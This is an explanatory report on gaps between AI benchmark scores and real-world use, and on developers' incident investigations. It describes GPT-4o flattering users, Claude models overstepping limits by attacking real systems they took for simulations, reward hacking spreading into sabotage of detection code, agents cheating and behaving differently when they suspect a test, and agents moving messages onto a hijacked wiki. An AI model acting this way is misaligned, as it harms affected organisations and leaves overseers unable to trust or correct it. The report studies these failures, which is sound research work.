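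Rewarding a model according to whether users accept its suggestions can teach it things that an ordinary coding benchmark leaves out. Suppose the reward is 0.7 for an accepted suggestion, −0.3 for a rejected one and 0 for making no suggestion. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, the expected reward for making a suggestion is 0.7*p* − 0.3(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.3. The model should therefore make a suggestion only when it estimates the chance of acceptance at more than 30%. A benchmark that asks for a completion every time can't measure how well a model decides when to offer one. An online test can, because it randomly assigns users to two versions of the model and compares how they respond.

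In the notation of the theory section, live training brings the tasks *D* close to the users' own tasks *U*, at least for existing customers, but the grader *r* can still differ from the users' real standard *u*. Users may accept code and notice a bug in it a week later, or reward a chatbot for flattering them, as happened with a 2025 release of GPT-4o. An online test that counts the same clicks as the reward would miss both problems. A developer would also need a slower measure, such as whether the code is still in the project after a month.

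### Rival explanations for modest effects

Benchmark scores have risen much faster than most of these measures of real work. Some explanations for this gap concern how developers train the model, and others concern the people and organisations around it.

| Explanation | What we should then see |
|---|---|
| Developers choose RL tasks with benchmarks in view | Larger gains on published benchmarks than on equally hard unpublished tasks |
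| Training simulations differ from real settings | Large effects in fields that a computer can simulate exactly, small ones elsewhere |
| People adopt the tools slowly | Large effects per use, and averages that grow without a new model |
| The model lacks context | Better results on new projects and with fuller requests |
| People are the bottleneck | More output from the model, with longer queues for review |
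| Users hand over only easy work | Little benefit from a better model until people give it harder jobs |

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, proposed the first explanation in November 2025. It fits both the gains that appeared on the 2024 AIME exam but disappeared on the 2025 one and the concentration of benchmarks in computing. Mehta and colleagues' agent is evidence against a strong version of the explanation, because it was trained on office work and still improved on a software benchmark. Hua's result fits Sutskever's explanation but supports several of the others at least as well.

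The journalist Timothy B. Lee argues for the second explanation in *This robotics concept helps explain the jaggedness of frontier capabilities* (2026). A robot can learn to walk in a simulation because the floor doesn't do anything. Learning to hammer that way is much harder, because a small error in simulating the forces between hand and hammer can produce a technique that fails with a real hammer. Lee argues that mathematics and programming are like walking, because a computer can reproduce their rules exactly, while most other office work depends on how people react, which nobody can simulate well.

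This explains why AI has changed programming and mathematics more than law or sales, but it doesn't explain results within programming as well. Python runs the same way in training and in use, yet many programs in OWE-Bench passed every visible check and then scored zero. It may be easy to simulate the rules a program follows but harder to simulate its future inputs and what its users will want.

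Lee's explanation and Sutskever's are hard to tell apart because work that is easy to simulate is also easy to turn into a benchmark. Tasks that a computer can simulate exactly but that no popular benchmark covers would help distinguish the two. If Sutskever is right, current models should be unexpectedly poor at these tasks. If only Lee is right, models should do well on them once developers include them in training, and the improvement should carry over to real use.

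Slow adoption clearly accounts for part of the small average effect of medical scribes. At Microsoft, the odds that an engineer would try Copilot CLI were about three times as high when more than a quarter of the colleagues under the same senior manager already used it. That could be because colleagues learn from each other or because similar people work together, but either way a useful tool can take months to spread. Slow adoption can't explain METR's first result, because the programmers used AI on most of the tasks where they could. It doesn't explain Hua's either, because 82% of the Fable 5 users' pull requests named that model in the three days before the suspension.

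Experiments directly support missing context as one reason models do worse in real use than on benchmarks. Models scored lower in RealSWE when requests were less detailed, and the programmers in METR's trial complained that the AI lacked their unwritten knowledge. But the effect in RealSWE was modest, so missing context is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

The bottleneck explanation is based on arithmetic. If writing code takes 40% of a programmer's week and an agent makes it eight times faster, the same work takes 0.6 + 0.4 ÷ 8 = 0.65 of a week, so the programmer is only about 1.5 times as fast overall. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review, cites records that the software vendor Faros AI collected from 22,000 developers. Their individual gains had lasted to May 2026, but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per pull request had all grown several times faster. In Hua's data, however,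 the median pull request was merged within half an hour and programmers usually merged their own, so waiting for a reviewer can't have held them back.

Some AI companies report much larger increases in output. Anthropic said that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Thomas Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculates that this would make a researcher more than twice as productive, if the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with the assumptions. Epoch AI estimated the hours of effort behind each day's work by 41 contributors to OpenAI's Codex, a coding agent. The share of days estimated at 12 hours or more rose from 7% in the third quarter of 2025 to 25% in the second quarter of 2026. Epoch AI doesn't treat this as proof that AI caused the rise, because nobody knows how long the work would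 have taken without AI.

These companies have unusually skilled users, early access to the best models and plenty of hard programming to delegate. If their gains are real, the same model can be far more useful in one workplace than in another, so a poor result elsewhere doesn't by itself show that the model fails to generalise. To attribute such a result to the model, researchers would also have to run it alone on the same tasks, with the information its users had, and find that it fails there too.

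## Incidents in which trained behaviour misfired in real settings

Field studies mostly count finished work, so they can miss changes in a model's behaviour, such as flattering its users or ignoring a restriction. Much of the evidence about behaviour comes from developers' published investigations of incidents. These reports vary in quality, but some link a model's behaviour in use to a particular part of its training.

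### Flattery that passed the tests

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, which had about 500 million weekly users according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI recognised the problem within two days and then restored the previous version.

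OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company came to release a sycophantic model update, one that tended to tell people what they wanted to hear. The model generally scored well on fixed tests of mathematics, coding and conversation, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the model because of the users' reaction, and later called this the wrong decision.

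OpenAI trains these models on a weighted combination of reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI believes the update's changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

A small change in the weights given to reward signals can have this effect. Suppose someone asks about a poor business plan. An honest reply scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on user approval, while a flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the main signal has 80% of the weight and user approval has the rest, the honest reply scores higher overall, 0.74 to 0.66. If the main signal has 60%, the flattering reply scores higher, 0.72 to 0.68. Training then reinforces flattery, although both signals still score the two replies as before.

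The user trial was poorly suited to catching the flattery because it measured thumbs-up ratings, among other things. In the notation of the theory section, the main loss came from the difference between the grader *r* and the users' real standard *u*, and a trial scored largely by *r* can't reveal that difference. The tasks had also changed. OpenAI found that people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than a year earlier, and flattery can do more harm in that advice than in a reply to someone who wants a poem.

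OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment. The update also changed how the model used its memory of past conversations and more recent data, and OpenAI doesn't report retraining the model without the thumbs-up and thumbs-down signal, so it is unclear how much of the flattery that signal caused. The explanation is still plausible, because the signal rewards something very close to flattery.

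### Real systems treated as simulations

The link to training is much less direct in four incidents involving Anthropic's Claude models. In each, a model gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during a cybersecurity test. The prompt described a fictional exercise without internet access and asked the model to find a hidden piece of information, but a configuration error had left the test connected to the internet.

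*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) found two recurring problems. The models tended to dismiss or misread evidence that the systems were real, and they were willing to risk harm to complete the task. The researchers tested this by rerunning the models from chosen points in the original records, sometimes with altered evidence.

| Model | Response to signs that the systems were real | Behaviour in the reruns |
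|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Kept describing them as simulated | Stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous |
| An internal research model | Decided it was in a copy of the internet, then recognised a real target and stopped | Usually carried on |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Recognised a real company but assumed it was part of the exercise | Carried on less often when given signs that it had no permission |

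In the fourth incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic has studied less closely, repeatedly tried to abandon its task.

The Mythos 5 result is the most informative about generalisation. When the researchers showed fresh copies of the model each piece of evidence separately, those copies were much more likely to identify a real system than the original had been during the incident. So the model could interpret the evidence but did not do so reliably while pursuing the task. This resembles goal misgeneralisation more than a loss of competence.

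Anthropic also built simulated versions of the situation in which the only solution lay outside the permitted area. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for the later model Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1, also a later model. These rates probably overstate how often the models would ordinarily behave this way, because another AI system was actively trying to provoke misconduct.

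The behaviour also appeared outside cybersecurity. In simulated software and data engineering tasks that the model could not complete within its limits, Mythos 5 tried to get past those limits in 59% of runs, Opus 5 in 15% and Mythos 5.1 in none. (Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as the worst model on this test, but its own chart puts Claude Sonnet 4.6 higher, at 70%.)

### What Anthropic found in the training data

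Many RL environments are simulations, so a model that assumes it is in one whenever the evidence is unclear will rarely lose reward. Anthropic suggests that its models may have learned a bias towards this assumption. In about one in 4,000 of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model did something reckless, dishonest or destructive and justified it by noting that the website or application was fake. Most of these episodes came from computer-use tasks in which a flaw made the intended solution unavailable.

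Anthropic found no definitive root cause. Milder forms of biased reasoning fell from 3.4% of Mythos 5's training episodes early in RL to 2.0% late in RL, which suggests that training did not directly reward them. RL could still have contributed. A model could learn a general assumption that systems are not real from thousands of harmless episodes in which it was correct, and the assumption would cause trouble only when a system was real.

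The evidence about what reduces the problem is better. Anthropic took a version of Mythos 5 from midway through RL and continued its training in two ways, one of which included more environments designed to teach appropriate limits. In some of these, a legitimate obstacle makes the task impossible, and the model earns the reward only by accepting failure. A grader scored biased reasoning in simulated scenarios from 1 to 10, with 10 the worst. The average was 5.2 for the midway version, 4.1 for the released Mythos 5 and 2.8 for the version with the extra environments.

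Anthropic tried early versions of such environments before releasing Mythos 5 but left them out of the final model's training. It was unsure of their quality and suspected they made the model lazy, and employees found the version trained without them much more usable. Anthropic now considers leaving them out a mistake. The employees' preference was probably a fair guide to how the model handled everyday work, but that work seldom involves an impossible task and an unblocked way into someone else's computer.

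### Cheating that spreads beyond the training tasks

An Anthropic experiment published in November 2025 tested more directly whether misbehaviour learned in one domain can spread to others. The researchers gave a model information on how to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it with RL on real coding environments whose graders it could exploit. One trick makes a program exit early in a way that the grader records as a pass.

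The model learned to cheat, as expected, and other misbehaviour increased at the same time. It cooperated with malicious users in tests and reasoned about harmful goals. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage that code in 12% of runs, though none of the training tasks had asked for sabotage.

Anthropic then gave the model ordinary safety training, using RLHF on chat-like prompts. Afterwards, the model behaved well in chat-like tests but still misbehaved in agent tasks. A developer who tests safety only in conversation could easily conclude, wrongly, that the training had worked. Good behaviour transferred poorly from chat to agent work, as skill did between WebShop and a simulated household, but more varied safety training helped.

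Changing one line of the prompt during RL to present cheating as acceptable in that setting reduced the later misbehaviour by 75% to 90%, even though the model still cheated on nearly every training task. The behaviour that carries over therefore seems to depend on more than which actions were rewarded. Plausibly, being rewarded for breaking rules makes a model more willing to break other rules, and exploiting a grader with permission doesn't break a rule.

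The experiment shows that this kind of spread can happen, but not how often it happens in normal training, because the researchers supplied the tricks and chose vulnerable environments. Anthropic later found a similar effect in a model closer to those it releases. It trained a variant of Claude Opus 4.8 in environments that encouraged reward hacking, then placed it in a simplified simulation of a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. The variant carried out the simulated attack in 38% of runs (interval 26% to 52%), while none of eight ordinary Claude models did. The model it was trained from also never made unauthorised attacks, and that comparison is more useful because it isolates the effect of the extra training.

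A mechanism that OpenAI calls reward-seeking could connect such cases. A reward-seeking model estimates what its grader will reward and acts on that estimate. In training, this can look identical to doing the task as intended. The model's behaviour differs from the intended behaviour when it meets a weak grader, or a setting in which it expects to be graded differently.

Anthropic suspects that reward hacking is also the main reason some Claude models tried to get past their limits more often than others in the simulated software and data engineering tasks, but says it has not confirmed this. The experiments make the suspicion reasonable, but they don't show that the released models learned this behaviour in the same way.

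### How much cheating varies between models

The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. For each of 20 models, it gives the share of runs with cheating, averaged over 25 scenarios. If RL inevitably taught models to cheat, one would expect high rates everywhere.

*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes the test, which defines cheating as tampering with the scoring, crossing a boundary, or reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose. In one scenario, an agent asked to free up space in a shared file store deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting the deletion.

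| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Differences near the top may be due to chance. The interval for Opus 5.5, for example, runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. The difference between 0.8% and 62.8% is far too large to be chance, and models from a single company also vary widely. Training capable agents therefore doesn't have to produce frequent cheating. But the tracker doesn't show whether better graders, extra safety training or something else produced the low rates.

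The rates also depend heavily on the scenarios and on what counts as cheating. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, counts an action as cheating if it goes outside the permitted scope or breaks an explicit rule. Under that definition, deleting another team's file might not count if no rule forbade it. The institute treats its rates as lower bounds because the AI monitor that reads the records can miss cases. In OWE-Bench, no model tried to exploit the grading in more than about 5% of runs.

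Gray Swan keeps its test items private, which makes it harder for developers to train on them. It pays for the public tests itself but sells private evaluations to AI developers, so it has a commercial interest in good relations with the companies it ranks.

### When a model suspects a test

A low cheating rate in tests is reassuring only if the model behaves the same way outside them, which is harder to assume for models that recognise tests. In November 2026, Help Net Security reported that Claude Mythos 5.2 was more likely than other recent Claude models to voice suspicion that it was being tested, and that Anthropic said this made the model's real-world behaviour harder to predict.

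Anthropic also looked for unspoken suspicion of being tested. An AI investigator used tools that read the model's internal activity, and a judge scored whether awareness of a test had shaped a choice. The judge found this in 43% of test records for Mythos 5.2, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes these figures from the model's safety documentation and objects that Anthropic barely estimates whether this awareness made the behaviour better or worse, or by how much.

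A small outside experiment suggests that the effect can be large. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) tested Claude Fable 5.2 on a task designed to tempt it into cheating. Fable 5.2 is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Adding one line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour reduced Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, while the older Fable 5.1's rate barely changed, from 57% to 53%. The result comes from one task and a couple of days' work, and peralice calls it very tentative.

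Suppose those two rates, 34% and 7%, also applied whenever the model did or didn't suspect a test on its own. If it suspected a test in 90% of test runs and 10% of real jobs, the measured and real cheating rates would be

test rate = 0.9 × 7% + 0.1 × 34% = 9.7%

real rate = 0.1 × 7% + 0.9 × 34% = 31.3%

An older version that never suspected it was being tested would cheat 34% of the time, both in the test and when customers used it. The test would then show cheating falling by more than two thirds between the versions, but customers would hardly notice a difference.

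A model that suspects it is being tested can also behave worse than it would in real use. In Anthropic's simulated cybersecurity exercises, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions only after stating that their surroundings were fake. They were right, and they might have stopped if the systems had been real. Believing that its conduct is being graded may make a model more cautious, while believing that nothing around it is real may make it reckless, so no fixed correction to a test score can account for both effects.

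Developers can measure part of the effect by running the same tasks with different cues about whether the model is being tested, as peralice did. This works less well if the model treats the cues as unreliable. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists as a limitation that awareness of being tested may be more common than the company believes.

### Counting incidents and finding their causes

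Reports from actual use avoid some of this problem, but they usually don't show how many times something could have gone wrong. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don’t do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 incidents that users described in public posts, and presents them as unverified reports. An AI model labelled 6.0% of them as reward hacking and 3.4% as severe. Even if every report were accurate, 6.0% would be a share of reports rather than of agent runs, and the total could rise simply because more people use agents.

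An incident rate can mislead if it uses the wrong denominator. Anthropic's four incidents comprised seven runs. Its widest search covered about 481 million records, which gives roughly one such run in 69 million. Its first search covered about 141,000 records in which a model might have had internet access, and found six of the seven runs, or one in 23,500. In the simulated exercises with no permitted solution, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs. These figures describe different situations, and the last is more relevant than the first to someone who plans to give an agent open internet access and a task that may be impossible.

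Which incidents become public depends on what developers look for and choose to publish. Anthropic missed one incident in its first search and found it only while preparing records for outside investigators. In the most serious incident, one of Anthropic's monitors flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions. The monitor flagged about 50% when the researchers removed the model's written reasoning, which kept describing the surroundings as simulated.

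Companies can also disclose incidents late. Moody (2026) writes in *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* that OpenAI seems to have known for many months about an incident in which its agents took over an old wiki to exchange messages. A company that investigates thoroughly and publishes promptly may therefore appear to have worse models than one that does neither.

The stated causes of an incident can also change. In its first account, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026), Anthropic regarded the incidents as closer to operational failures, in which the models attacked real systems because they believed the systems were simulated. Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies* quotes Anthropic's warning that the cases were isolated and not part of a controlled comparison. By September, Anthropic had concluded that it should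 not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based only on their written reasoning.

Rerunning an incident with altered evidence can show what a model responds to, but finding the cause in training requires retraining the model with one thing changed. For GPT-4o, that would mean repeating the April update once without the signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and once with that signal as the only change, then measuring flattery each time.
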